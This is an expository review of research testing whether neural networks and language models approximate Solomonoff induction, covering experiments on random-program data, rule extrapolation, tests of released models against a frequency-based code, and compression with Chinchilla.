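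The main example is parity, where the output is 1 if an odd number of the inputs in a hidden subset are 1s. With 100 inputs, it takes 100 bits to specify the subset, and linear algebra can usually identify it from slightly more than 100 random examples. A Bayesian mixture over all the subsets would need about as many. But a guessed subset that is wrong about a single input gives the correct output only half the time, the same as one that is wrong about fifty, so gradient descent gets no signal that it is getting closer.

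Parity is an extreme case of a sensitive function, one whose output changes when a single input changes. A short program can compute parity, but a network trained only on inputs and answers may never find it. Dmitry notes that a network could still learn parity indirectly, for instance if it already understood some language and logic. The chain-of-thought experiments described earlier suggest another way, which is to train the network on worked examples that split a sensitive function into small steps that are easy to learn.

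Researchers disagree about how typical parity is. Some think gradient descent usually behaves much like drawing random parameter settings until one fits the data, in which case parameter volume would explain most of what networks learn. Parity is an exception, but it doesn't show how often the two methods differ on ordinary data.

Training can also produce something that resembles a mixture. Kaarel describes early work on networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The networks' output appears to be a sum over many small circuits, each only somewhat better than chance. Solomonoff induction similarly adds up the predictions of many programs, but the circuits come from a narrow and peculiar set.

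Making a network wider doesn't necessarily expand that repertoire. A commenter in the same discussion made a rough calculation, which they say could be wrong, for networks whose width grows without limit under one standard kind of initialisation. It suggests that such a network only adjusts the weights on a fixed set of patterns and learns no intermediate variables, which would make it more like a polynomial fit than a search for short programs. If the calculation is right, extra width can take a network further from program induction, at least with that initialisation.

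### The cost of running time

According to the comment, networks also resemble circuits more than programs. A short program that runs for a long time may have no small circuit that does the same job. Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, but speed priors penalise it. A typical speed prior gives program p a weight of about 2^−ℓ(p)/t(p), where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits and t(p) is its running time. Levin search makes the same trade-off. Under this prior, a 50-bit program counts as if it had about 60 bits if it runs for 1,000 steps, and about 70 if it runs for a million.

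A network that answers in a single pass penalises running time much more heavily than a speed prior does. Each layer has its own parameters, so a rule that must run 20 times in sequence needs 20 copies. If one copy takes 50 bits of parameter volume, 20 copies take 1,000 bits, whereas a speed prior would count the same program as about 54 bits.

With a chain of thought, the same parameters carry out every step, so the rule takes about 50 bits to encode whether it runs 20 times or 20,000, as long as the chain fits in the context window. This is more like the truncated Solomonoff prior, in which steps carry no penalty up to a limit. In practice, errors add a penalty. If each step is 99.9% reliable, a chain of 1,000 steps is right 37% of the time, a penalty of 1.4 bits. The penalty grows in proportion to the number of steps, reaching 144 bits at 100,000 steps, compared with 17 under the speed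 prior.

Longer reasoning can therefore change which hypotheses are easy for a network to compute, even though its parameters stay the same. It makes long calculations that follow short rules easier to carry out. But the network still has to learn the rule, and some short rules, such as parity, can be hard to learn.

### Does ordinary training approximate the Solomonoff prior?

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) make the strongest claim for ordinary language models. They argue that reducing the training loss brings a model closer to the Solomonoff prior, and that the model's next-token predictions approximate Solomonoff induction.

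Wan and Mei's proof turns the model into a family of programs. Each program contains the trained model, a compressed code from which the model can reconstruct the text x, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed for generating what comes next. They add up the weights of these programs over all seeds and call the total M̄(x). Since M(x) includes every program that prints x, M̄(x) can't exceed it. A model with a lower loss on x gives a shorter code, which raises M̄(x) towards M(x).

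Wan and Mei's construction doesn't count the length of the model, because they build the trained weights into the reference machine. Writing down a large network can take over a trillion bits, while a program can quote a 1,000-token text in about 17,000 bits. On an ordinary machine, programs that contain the model would therefore have a negligible share of M(x). Building in the weights avoids this problem, but it gives every training run its own machine and its own M, so the M to be approximated changes with the model. Sterkenburg's objection also applies, since one could build in a much worse predictor in the same way.

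Zenil and colleagues also point out that a rising lower bound need not approach the quantity it bounds, because the programs outside the family may still hold most of the weight. They report that a 2026 version of Wan and Mei's paper explicitly assumes the missing condition, that M̄(x) is already close to M(x) for the text so far.

With the code in the 2025 paper, this assumption fails for long texts. Wan and Mei estimate that the code uses two bits per token more than the model's log loss, which puts M̄(x) below the model's own probability for x by a factor of at least 4 per token. By dominance, M(x) is always at least a fixed fraction of that probability. Ignoring that fixed fraction, M̄(x) is smaller than M(x) by a factor of about 10^60 after 100 tokens. A better code would need only a couple of extra bits for the whole text, but the way Wan and Mei encode the remaining numbers would still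 leave a gap that grows as a power of the text length.

The missing factors are nearly the same for every possible next token, so they cancel when Wan and Mei rescale M̄'s predictions to add up to 1. The result is the model's own next-token distribution, which they used to construct M̄. The proof doesn't show whether that distribution resembles M's.

Wan and Mei also use the theory to explain why longer reasoning helps. In Solomonoff's convergence theorem, predictions improve as the number of observed symbols t increases, and they treat extra reasoning as a larger t. But t counts symbols from the environment, and reasoning tokens aren't new observations because the model writes them itself. The theory did suggest one practical method, choosing prompt examples on which the model has low confidence. In tests on spam detection, emotion recognition and news classification, this worked better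 than choosing high-confidence examples. The result is useful, but many theories of learning would predict that difficult examples are more informative.

Zenil and colleagues' main objection is that minimising log loss trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its data and doesn't itself favour short programs. They add that if developers filter the data or repeat some of it, the best predictor becomes the altered distribution. When an architecture can't represent that distribution exactly, training pushes the model towards the closest one it can represent.

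The objection rules out any argument from the loss alone, but it has less bearing on finite training sets, where many functions can fit the data equally well and so have the same loss. Which of these functions the network learns then depends on parameter volume and gradient descent, either of which could favour short programs. Zenil and colleagues found no sign of such a preference in their measurements of released models.

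### Seven hypotheses about transformers

Young and Witbrock treat the question as open and propose seven hypotheses. The first three are that transformers can be modelled as approximations of Solomonoff induction, that they approximate it better than other predictors do, and that they approximate it while processing a prompt. The fourth is that gradient descent does something similar during training. The other three are weaker. Two are the limited-memory inductor and the mixture of simpler machines mentioned earlier, and the last is that gradient descent gives far more weight to simpler kinds of machine.

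They count universality in favour of the stronger hypotheses, since both recurrent networks and transformers can imitate any Turing machine in principle. They suggest that one could form a mixture of programs by building a network for each program and averaging the parameters. This is unlikely to work, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't generally average their outputs. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can reproduce its input if one neuron passes on positive inputs and the other passes on negative inputs. Swapping the neurons gives a second network that does the same thing, but averaging the two networks' parameters makes every weight zero, so the output is always zero.

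Young and Witbrock also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a randomly initialised network contains smaller networks that could reach similar performance if trained alone. Because a recurrent network needs only 1,058 neurons to imitate a universal Turing machine, they think it reasonable that large random networks contain something close to most programs. Training would then increase the weight of the useful ones. But the hypothesis concerns networks that become useful after training, so it doesn't show that the programs exist before training, or that shorter ones start with more weight.

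The evidence against the unrestricted hypothesis comes mostly from experiments. Young and Witbrock cite work in which transformers generalised well on tasks that a finite-state automaton can solve and worse on tasks that require more powerful machines. Limited numerical precision restricts the memory available for imitating a Turing machine, and many programs running in the same neurons would interfere with each other's memory. They conclude that a mixture of finite-state automata, or of other simple machines, may be a better model of a transformer. This fits the results on single passes and gradient descent better than the unrestricted hypothesis does. A chain of thought makes more powerful machines available, but their weight in the mixture still depends on training.

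### What human text adds

No data can supply the initial bias towards some hypotheses over others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with functions on the numbers 0 to 18. Suppose we observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives f(0) = 0, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken modulo 19, also fits and gives f(0) = 9. There are 19^16 functions that fit, divided equally among the 19 possible values of f(0).

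Experience with earlier problems doesn't remove the difficulty, because generalising from them to the next one is itself a learning problem that needs its own bias. For a network, that bias comes from the architecture and the training method. Training on text then changes what counts as simple for the network.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe this change by measuring program length relative to the information a predictor already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with a copy can specify it in a few words. They prove that Solomonoff induction with access to such background information trails another predictor by at most the amount of further information that predictor contains about the data, so a predictor can do much better only if it has, in effect, some of the answers built in.

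For a language model with training text D, the relevant measure would be closer to the conditional complexity K(h | D) than to K(h). The spelling of English, the rules of chess and the syntax of a programming language all take long programs to describe from scratch, but a trained model can use them with little further description. Young and Witbrock similarly suggest that training may resemble choosing a universal machine with short codes for the patterns in the training text.

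The theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues applies to an ideal predictor that can use all its background information and has unlimited time to compute. A network keeps only part of its training text and can't always retrieve what it has kept. They cite preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate this ideal predictor, but the proof doesn't depend on how any network works.

Shared training text could also explain why different models often agree, just as computable approximations to M agree when they share hypotheses. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that forcing all such approximations to agree would mean ruling out some computable sequences from the start. Agreement between models trained on much the same text is therefore weak evidence that they are approaching a universal prior. Training on that text does not increase the weight of a short program unrelated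 to it, which still depends on the architecture and on what gradient descent can find.

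## Experiments that train networks on the outputs of random programs

Training a network on human text is a weak test of whether networks can learn the Solomonoff prior, because people chose the text. A more direct test is to generate random programs, run them, and train a network to predict their outputs. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so the training data is already weighted by program length. Grau-Moya and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind.

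### Learning a prior from its samples

Suppose the four programs in the earlier example are the only ones that print 0101. If we run the machine on random coin flips 25,600 times, about 1,200 of the outputs begin with 0101. About 900 of these continue with a 0, because programs A and D print a 0 next, and the other 300 continue with a 1. A network trained only on the outputs, without the programs or their lengths, gets the lowest average log loss by giving a 0 a probability of 900/1,200, or 3/4. The Solomonoff prior gives a 0 the same probability.

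Grau-Moya and colleagues prove the general version for the truncated prior. As the number of samples grows, the share of samples that begin with a string x tends to the prior probability of x. Because some programs stop before the maximum output length and training leaves out the loss after they stop, the network learns the rescaled version of the truncated prior. If the limits on program length, running time and output length also grow during training, the target tends to the rescaled version of M.

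The argument requires an unlimited number of samples, as well as enough capacity and perfect optimisation. The machine in these experiments has seven equally likely instructions, so a particular program of ten instructions comes up about once in 282 million samples. Each network trained on about 64 million sequences, so most programs of ten or more instructions never occurred, and the network had to predict their outputs by generalising from other programs. The proof does not establish how well it would do so.

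### The machine and the networks

The machine, BrainPhoque, runs a variant of Brainf*ck, a minimal programming language. A program can move a pointer along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in the current cell, print that number, and repeat a bracketed group of instructions until the current cell contains 0. For example, the program +[.] raises the first cell to 1 and then prints 1s forever. Each cell holds one of 17 values, and every random string of instructions is a valid program.

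Grau-Moya and colleagues gave each program 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells, and cut off its output at 256 symbols. A program that fills all 256 positions averages fewer than four steps per symbol, so the networks had to predict the results of very little computation.

They compared transformers with four kinds of recurrent network, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The four were a plain recurrent network, an LSTM (which learns what to keep in memory and what to discard), and two networks with an external memory, one using a stack and the other a tape. Each architecture came in three sizes. The smallest transformer had two layers of width 16, and the largest had six layers of width 256, which is still far smaller than current language models. They trained every network for 500,000 iterations on batches of 128 sequences and repeated each run from three random starting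 points.

They also trained networks on two simpler kinds of data. One is random bits from variable-order Markov sources, where the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and the values of those bits determine how many of them matter. The other is data from 15 tasks in the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies problems by the kind of memory they require.

| Level | Memory required | Example task |
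|---|---|---|
| regular | a fixed number of states | is the number of b's even? |
| context-free | a stack | reverse a string |
| context-sensitive | a finite tape | add two binary numbers |

The tasks come from *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang et al., 2022), which trained a separate network on each task and tested it on longer inputs. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on all 15 tasks together. Each sequence contained several questions and answers from one task, and the network had to work out which task it was. Only the answers counted towards the score.

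### Results at the training length

Larger networks generally had lower regret on all three kinds of data. The Markov results are the most informative, because an algorithm called context tree weighting can compute the exact Bayesian mixture over these sources, with up to 24 bits of context. The largest transformer matched this optimal predictor, and the largest LSTM came close. These results are good evidence that training can teach a network to average over many hypotheses with nearly the right weights, which the theorems about expressivity didn't establish.

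But the class of Markov sources is far simpler than the class of programs. Under the experiment's sampling rule, about 70% of the sources depend on at most the last two bits. Capacity still made a clear difference, since smaller networks did well only on sources with very short contexts. The network with a tape for extra memory was among the worst performers on this data, apparently because it didn't learn to use the tape.

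The largest transformer did best on the Chomsky-hierarchy tasks by a clear margin. On program outputs, all architectures reached fairly good accuracy, and regret increased with program length. However, Grau-Moya and colleagues report that only about one in 5,000 sampled programs produced an irregular pattern. If they drew their 6,000 test sequences the same way, only about one would have been irregular. Good average accuracy therefore mostly reflects success on simple repetitive sequences, and Li and Teng's theorems show that it can coexist with large errors in rare environments.

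### The "Solomonoff upper bound"

All the networks had a lower loss on program outputs than a baseline called the Solomonoff upper bound. This bound is only an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor, whose actual loss could be far lower, so the result doesn't show that the networks outperformed it.

To calculate the bound, Grau-Moya and colleagues took the program that generated each test sequence, removed some unnecessary instructions, and counted log2 7, or about 2.8 bits, for each instruction that remained. M would add the weights of all the other programs with the same output, which can only reduce the loss. The clean-up also misses many redundancies, because it removes only certain kinds, such as pairs of instructions that cancel out. For example, >+[.] prints the same 1s as +[.] after a useless move to the next cell. The clean-up would leave this move in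 place, so the bound would be 14.0 bits instead of 11.2.

Grau-Moya and colleagues call the bound loose but say that beating it isn't trivial, because it is calculated using the true program, which the networks can't access. That's fair, but a network can beat the bound on many sequences just by learning how often each simple output occurs. The loss of the truncated prior itself would be a better comparison, because no network can beat it on average over samples from the prior, and a network's distance from it would show how close training had come. Nobody has measured this distance for BrainPhoque, since there are about 8 × 10^16 programs of 20 instructions alone.

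### Longer sequences and other tasks

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained the networks on sequences of 256 symbols and also tested them on sequences of 1,024. On all three kinds of data, the transformers' predictions quickly got worse after symbol 256, and their regret was often ten times that of the other architectures. Making the transformers larger didn't prevent this. LSTMs generalized best to the longer sequences.

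The training loss covers only the first 256 symbols, so a network can match the truncated prior perfectly and still predict anything afterwards. One likely cause of the failure is that these transformers receive a code for each position and were not trained on the codes for later positions. A predictor that had identified the program +[.] and was still running it would also predict symbol 257 correctly, so the transformers had learned something else that worked only within the output limit.

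What the networks learned transferred partly to other kinds of data. Transformers trained on BrainPhoque outputs were slightly more accurate than random guessing on the Chomsky-hierarchy tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the Markov data. Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that the networks learned a broad set of transferable patterns. The evidence for that is modest, because a network can beat random guessing just by learning which symbols are frequent.

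### Equal loss, different rules

Another way to test generalisation is to give a network a prompt that breaks one of the rules its training data follows. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, trained networks on six artificial languages, each defined by two rules. In one of them, every string starts with *b* and contains an even number of *a*'s. A prompt that starts with *a* breaks the first rule, but the network can still complete it so that the number of *a*'s is even. The table gives results for this language, averaged over five training runs. Mamba is a recent architecture that, like a recurrent network, carries a state forward.

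| Network | Test loss | Even number of a's, normal prompts | Even number of a's, rule-breaking prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.276 | 93% | 86% |
| Mamba | 0.274 | 63% | 59% |
| Transformer | 0.277 | 39% | 45% |
| Chance | – | 50% | 50% |

The three networks had almost the same test loss but behaved very differently, so average log loss alone couldn't show which rule each had learned. The transformer's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points on the rule-breaking prompts. It did best of the three on the context-free and context-sensitive languages, which need more powerful memory. Its difficulty with even numbers fits the earlier point that parity is hard to learn by gradient descent, even though a short program can compute it.

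Mészáros and colleagues also propose how a predictor should handle such prompts. Their standard, inspired by the Solomonoff prior, favours the simplest theory consistent with the training data. As evidence that transformers have a similar bias, they show that a network trained on strings of a's followed by equally many b's first learned the easier rule and then narrowed its predictions to the full language. This shows a preference for what is simple for a transformer, but the results on even numbers suggest that this differs from what is simple for a universal machine.

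### Choosing which programs to run

Most random programs produce uninteresting outputs, so training on uniformly sampled programs wastes computation. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that non-uniform sampling can preserve universality. If a computable rule gives every finite program a positive probability, and that probability tends to zero as any program is extended, the resulting mixture is exactly the Solomonoff prior of some other universal machine. They fitted a simple sampling rule to programs with interesting outputs, which raised the share of such programs from 0.02% to 2.5%. They had not yet retrained their networks on the new samples.

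Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, take this idea much further on a similar machine. One network, the generator, writes programs, and another, the learner, trains to predict their outputs. The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for outputs that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can earn that reward by printing random bytes. They instead chose a reward that is high when training on an output would change the learner's parameters in the same direction as its recent training did. Structure that the learner can build on should produce such changes, but noise should not.

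The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters and trained on up to 34 billion bytes, with a context of 4,096 bytes. Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on text, images, audio and other natural data that it had never trained on. Its loss fell steadily as they used more computation. They also trained networks on programs drawn from a fixed Solomonoff-style prior on the same machine, and those networks improved much more slowly. In 164 million programs from the fixed prior, Cowsik and colleagues found sequences that grow by a constant amount, but no geometric, Fibonacci, quadratic or cubic sequences. The generator had produced all of these by round 512.

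The slow progress with the fixed prior is compatible with Solomonoff's theory. Suppose the shortest useful program for some natural data takes 40,000 bits (five kilobytes). Over a 4,096-byte context, the dominance guarantee then allows a regret of almost ten bits per byte, which is more than the eight bits per byte that uniform guessing loses. Even a perfect copy of the fixed prior might therefore predict natural data poorly within one context window. The generator may do better because it shifts weight towards programs whose patterns also occur in natural data. This amounts to choosing a more useful machine, but because the target changes, the result is harder to describe as convergence to one M.

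The distribution learned through self-play gave better predictions on images, music and audio, but networks trained on the outputs of random grammars predicted text and code better. Natural data also had some influence on the test, because Cowsik and colleagues used the loss on web text and DNA to choose their training settings, though never to update the parameters.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) uses neural networks as the random programs. Bloem feeds random characters through an LSTM with random parameters, feeds some of the results through further random LSTMs, and trains a transformer to predict the outputs. Without training on real data, the transformer predicted Wikipedia text and computer code better than a simple model that counts short patterns in the same context. Larger transformers did better still. However, the transformer did not beat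 the simple model on most of the artificial tests, including one in which six random bits are followed by the same bits in reverse. Bloem acknowledges that a universal predictor should solve such a task, and that calling his method universal is a slight overstatement.

Both kinds of pre-training sped up later training on natural data but made much less difference to the final result. In Bloem's experiment, the pre-trained network reached a similar loss about a million examples sooner than one that started from scratch. In the experiment by Cowsik and colleagues, training on images took 421 million bytes instead of 588 million, and the difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end. Neither comparison includes the computation used for pre-training.

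### Searching a list of programs

Zenil and colleagues compared a small transformer with methods that search explicitly through a list of 11,250 programs. Each program generates a binary sequence, for example by repeating a pattern or applying a rule that combines earlier bits. From this list they chose 48 ambiguous targets, 12 from each of four families. Each method was given the first 16 bits of a target and had to predict the next 64. The researchers gradually raised the maximum program length from 4 to 26 bits. The results below are for the 26-bit limit.

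| Method | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Target identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer transformer | 0.544 | 0% |
| Context tree weighting | 0.538 | 2% |
| Mixture weighted by program length | 0.654 | 10% |
| Unweighted mixture | 0.748 | 17% |

As the limit on program length rose, the methods that searched the list became more accurate. This confirms that predictions can improve when more computation allows a search to include the right hypothesis. The transformer stayed at 0.544 because raising the limit changed nothing about it.

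The transformer was also an extremely weak baseline. Zenil and colleagues trained it from scratch for 450 steps on only the 16 bits that it then had to continue, whereas the search methods had a list that included the answer. Its average log loss on the next bit was 6.89, while giving each bit a probability of one half would have produced a loss of 1. This suggests that it memorised the 16 bits and then made confident mistakes. Zenil and colleagues say that it doesn't stand in for a large language model. A fairer test would train a transformer on outputs from the whole list, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did with BrainPhoque, and then show it 16 bits of a new sequence.

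The advantage came from having the right list rather than from Solomonoff's weighting, since the mixture that ignored program length was more accurate than the one that used it. This isn't surprising, because the researchers chose equal numbers of targets from each family instead of choosing them in proportion to 2^−ℓ.

In a separate test, Zenil and colleagues did train a network on samples from a class of 177,591 deterministic programs. The network trailed a simple code that predicts each symbol from the frequencies so far by 112.4 bits, and the gap was still growing by 5.1 bits per symbol. A mixture that gave this code a weight of 1/10 trailed it by only 3.3 bits, as dominance guarantees. But the frequency code isn't one of the programs in the class. On a sequence that none of those programs prints, even the exact mixture over the class would eventually incur infinite loss. The result shows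 the value of including a fallback hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence about whether the network learned the class it trained on.

### Raising the limits

The evidence that capacity helps comes from experiments that enlarge the network but keep the limits on the data fixed. Testing whether networks approach M would also require raising the limits on program length, running time and output, and checking that larger networks still approximate the harder target. The closest attempt is a side experiment by Bloem, who generated training data with the machine of Grau-Moya and colleagues and raised its limits by factors of 10, 50 and 250. He kept the transformer the same size and measured how well it predicted his own test data, not how close it came to each truncated prior. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a larger network would match those priors.

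Bloem's theory shows why success at every finite limit on the number of steps may not carry over to unlimited computation. He proves that for any number of steps n, a long enough chain of random networks gives positive weight to everything a universal machine can do in n steps. The proof uses one random network for each step, so the guaranteed weight shrinks exponentially with n. If one random network in 1,000 performed a step correctly, which is a very generous assumption, a 100-step calculation would carry a penalty of about 1,000 bits. Bloem's training sequences have 512 symbols of eight bits each, or 4,096 bits, so beyond about 410 steps the guarantee is weaker than uniform guessing.

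## Tests of released language models as universal predictors

The networks in the last section trained on the outputs of random programs, whereas released language models train mainly on text. If language models also predict program outputs well, they have learned something more general than how people write.

In 2025, a theoretical computer scientist spent a week testing GPT-2 as a universal predictor. GPT-2 is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019 in several sizes. The experimenter used an adapted version of Grau-Moya and colleagues' program sampler to generate 10,000 binary sequences, written as comma-separated digits. GPT-2 also assigns probability to words and punctuation, so the experimenter kept only the probabilities of 0 and 1 and rescaled them to add up to 1.

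One baseline was a set of Markov models, which predict the next bit from the last few bits. They were trained on 10,000 other sequences. Another baseline was a transformer trained on program outputs, though for only about a tenth as many steps as Grau-Moya and colleagues used. All the GPT-2 models easily beat the Markov models, and giving the Markov models more context hardly helped. The transformer trained on program outputs had the lowest loss, but not by much. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

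The Markov models were easy to beat. A model that predicts from only the last three bits treats 111 the same way whether or not a hundred other 1s came before it. GPT-2 also uses the earlier bits, so it can assign a higher probability to another 1 as the run gets longer. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that very few random programs print anything irregular, so much of GPT-2's success may come from continuing simple repetitions.

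The larger models seemed slightly better on long sequences. The experimenter suggested that these models may expect ordinary text more strongly and take longer to recognise a different task, but did not test this. The experimenter also described the analysis as rushed, and the averages combine sequences of different lengths. The experiment checked whether the comparison between GPT-2 and Solomonoff induction would fail an easy test. It didn't, but GPT-2 may be using another method that happens to work on these sequences.

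One reader of the results suggested that a model could score well even by trying guesses at random until one fitted, provided its internal language is flexible and has many more ways of writing simple patterns than complicated ones. Its predictions would then look somewhat like those of the Solomonoff prior, M, and good scores would mainly show that the internal language is expressive.

### A class small enough to enumerate

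Nobody can compute M's predictions, so the GPT-2 test couldn't measure how far the models' predictions were from M's. Zenil and colleagues instead used a class of 177,591 programs, each of which prints a sequence of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They could compute the weighted mixture for this class exactly, and had trained their own network on it in the earlier experiment.

| Kind of program | Number | Length in bits |
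|---|---|---|
| print one digit forever | 3 | 3.58 |
| repeat a block of two to five digits | 360 | 6.17 to 12.25 |
| choose each digit from the last one | 81 | 9.34 |
| choose each digit from the last two | 177,147 | 20.43 |

Each digit a program specifies adds log2 3 (about 1.58) bits to its length, and a few more bits identify the kind of program. A rule of the last kind needs eleven digits, one for each of the nine possible pairs and two to start the sequence. A program that prints one digit forever therefore has over 100,000 times the weight of such a rule in the mixture.

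For comparison, Zenil and colleagues used the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, the frequency-based code from their earlier experiment. It gives each digit a probability proportional to one half plus the number of times the digit has appeared so far. After 0, 0, 1, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 are 56%, 33% and 11%. The code ignores the order of the digits and does not favor short programs.

By dominance, a mixture that gives this code a weight of 1/10 needs at most 3.32 bits more than the code on any sequence. For each language model, Zenil and colleagues looked for the sequence on which the model needed the most extra bits compared with the code.

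### Trailing a simple code

The researchers tested 26 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, from five model families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They gave each one a string of digits without spaces, recorded the probabilities it assigned to 0, 1 and 2 as the next token, and rescaled those probabilities to add up to 1.

| Predictor | Most bits behind the code after 24 digits |
|---|---|
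| Mixture with the code at weight 1/10 | 3.32 |
| Best checkpoint | 4.5 |
| Median checkpoint | 36.5 |
| Worst checkpoint | 128 |

A predictor that always gives each possible digit a probability of 1/3 trails the code by at most 32.4 bits after 24 digits, and this largest gap occurs when a single digit keeps repeating. About half of the checkpoints therefore did worse in their worst case than a predictor that never learns. A model that trails by 128 bits gives the actual digits, on average, about a fortieth of the probability that the code gives them, so the models must have made confident predictions that were wrong.

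However, a gap above 3.32 bits doesn't show that a model is far from M. Zenil and colleagues derived that limit from a weight of 1/10, which they chose. The code's weight in M depends on the length of its shortest program. If that program takes 50 bits on some machine, M itself could trail the code by about 50 bits. Dominance rules out only a gap that grows without bound. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy the guarantee with a larger constant.

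They therefore extended the test to 256 digits for six checkpoints. In three of these, the gap stayed nearly level from digit 96 onwards.

| Checkpoint | Gap from digit 96 to digit 256 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 6.7 to 8.3 bits |
| Qwen3 base model, 30 billion | 7.2 to 7.7 bits |
| Ministral base model, 14 billion | 12.0 to 13.1 bits |

A mixture that gave the code a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,192 would behave this way. In the other three checkpoints, the gap kept growing, by roughly 20% to 50% each time the length doubled. The sequence grew faster than the gap, so the average gap per digit still shrank. A test of 256 digits can't confirm that a gap that has leveled off won't grow again on longer sequences.

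Zenil and colleagues also tested whether any weighting of the 177,591 programs could reproduce a model's predictions. They rejected this in 80 of 91 tests. The other 11 were inconclusive because the model's probabilities varied too much between repeated readings of the same text. But every program in the class is deterministic, so a model fails this test if it gives any noticeable probability to a continuation that none of them prints. M would fail too, because it includes programs outside the class.

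### Model size and post-training

The best and worst results came from models of similar size. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters trailed the code by 4.5 bits, while Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion trailed it by 121 to 128 bits, depending on how precisely the server stored its parameters. Precision made little difference. For a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters, the gap stayed between 35 and 39 bits as storage fell from 8.5 to 1.9 bits per parameter.

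Zenil and colleagues tested for an effect of model size by measuring how a model's losses depend on the length of the program that generated the sequence. They gave each model a score, where 0 matches the mixture, which favours short programs, and 1 matches the code, which ignores program length. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score fell from 1.42 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.08 at 27 billion, as expected if larger models come closer to the mixture. In the Gemma 4 family, it rose from 0.70 at 2 billion parameters to 1.63 at 31 billion.

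Neither trend is reliable. The two smallest Gemma models belong to a series with a different architecture, and how the researchers wrote the digits had a large effect. When they put a space after each digit, the fall in the Qwen3.5 family between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters disappeared, leaving only the step to 27 billion. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model moved from 2.47 to −1.74, a larger change than either trend. Zenil and colleagues conclude that they have not established an effect of scale in either direction, and note that testing only one family would have shown a clean trend.

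Another problem is that rescaling discards the probability a model gives to other continuations, such as a comma, a line break or a digit such as 7. The discarded share was up to 83% for one checkpoint. Outside the Gemma family, a model's score closely follows this share. The three checkpoints whose gap stayed level also had the largest shares discarded, so their apparent success may partly result from the rescaling.

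Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. It changed the scores very little.

| Model | Base | Assistant | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, 14 billion parameters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both base models were already close to 0, so post-training had little room to bring them closer to the mixture. Different software had also converted the base models for use on the server, which could hide a real effect or create a false one.

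If the models were approaching a common prior, the weightings of programs that best fit their predictions should be similar. The correlation between different checkpoints' weightings was only about 0.2, and it was no higher within a family than between families. However, no weighting fitted most of the models well, so this is weak evidence about their actual priors.

### Predictions without written reasoning

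In both experiments, the researchers read the next-digit probabilities directly and the models wrote no intermediate reasoning, so the results don't show what more inference compute would add. A reasoning model might work out the rule in writing before it answers, or write a program and run it.

Some researchers test this ability by asking a model for a short program that prints a given sequence. In one experiment, 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on synthetic sequences outperformed the best prompted models by more than 40% on synthetic sequences. But they did poorly on real data, and every model did poorly on long sequences. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, proposes a related test for frontier models, based on compressed models of data and recursive prediction.

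The title of Zenil and colleagues' paper says that language models are not Solomonoff induction estimators, a claim that goes well beyond their measurements. In the text, they limit their claims to served models predicting the next digit, on this class of programs and with this way of writing the digits. They also say the results don't rule out a neural system carrying out algorithmic induction. A companion paper is meant to give the full protocol, but it doesn't seem to be publicly available yet.

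The results still count against Wan and Mei's claim that lower training loss brings a model closer to Solomonoff induction. The Gemma model with 31 billion parameters presumably predicts text better than its smaller relatives, yet one of those came much closer to the code, trailing it by only 39 bits. If lower loss on text reliably had the claimed effect, such a large reversal on short strings of digits would be surprising.

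### Compressing images and speech with text models

Compression can test language models on unfamiliar kinds of real data. Arithmetic coding uses a predictor's probabilities to compress a file losslessly, and the compressed size in bits almost exactly equals the predictor's total log loss on the file. The compressed size therefore measures how well the predictor predicted the data.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind models trained on text. They converted small greyscale images and recorded speech into text characters and gave these to the models in blocks of 2,048 bytes. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so a model could adapt to the new data only within a block. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, not counting the size of the model.

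| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2, a standard method | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 108.8 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 | 101.6 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |

The largest Chinchilla model compressed images better than the specialised image format PNG, and speech better than the specialised audio format FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for this model, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, than its full results do.) Larger Chinchilla models did better on every kind of data, so the benefit of scale in this family extended beyond text.

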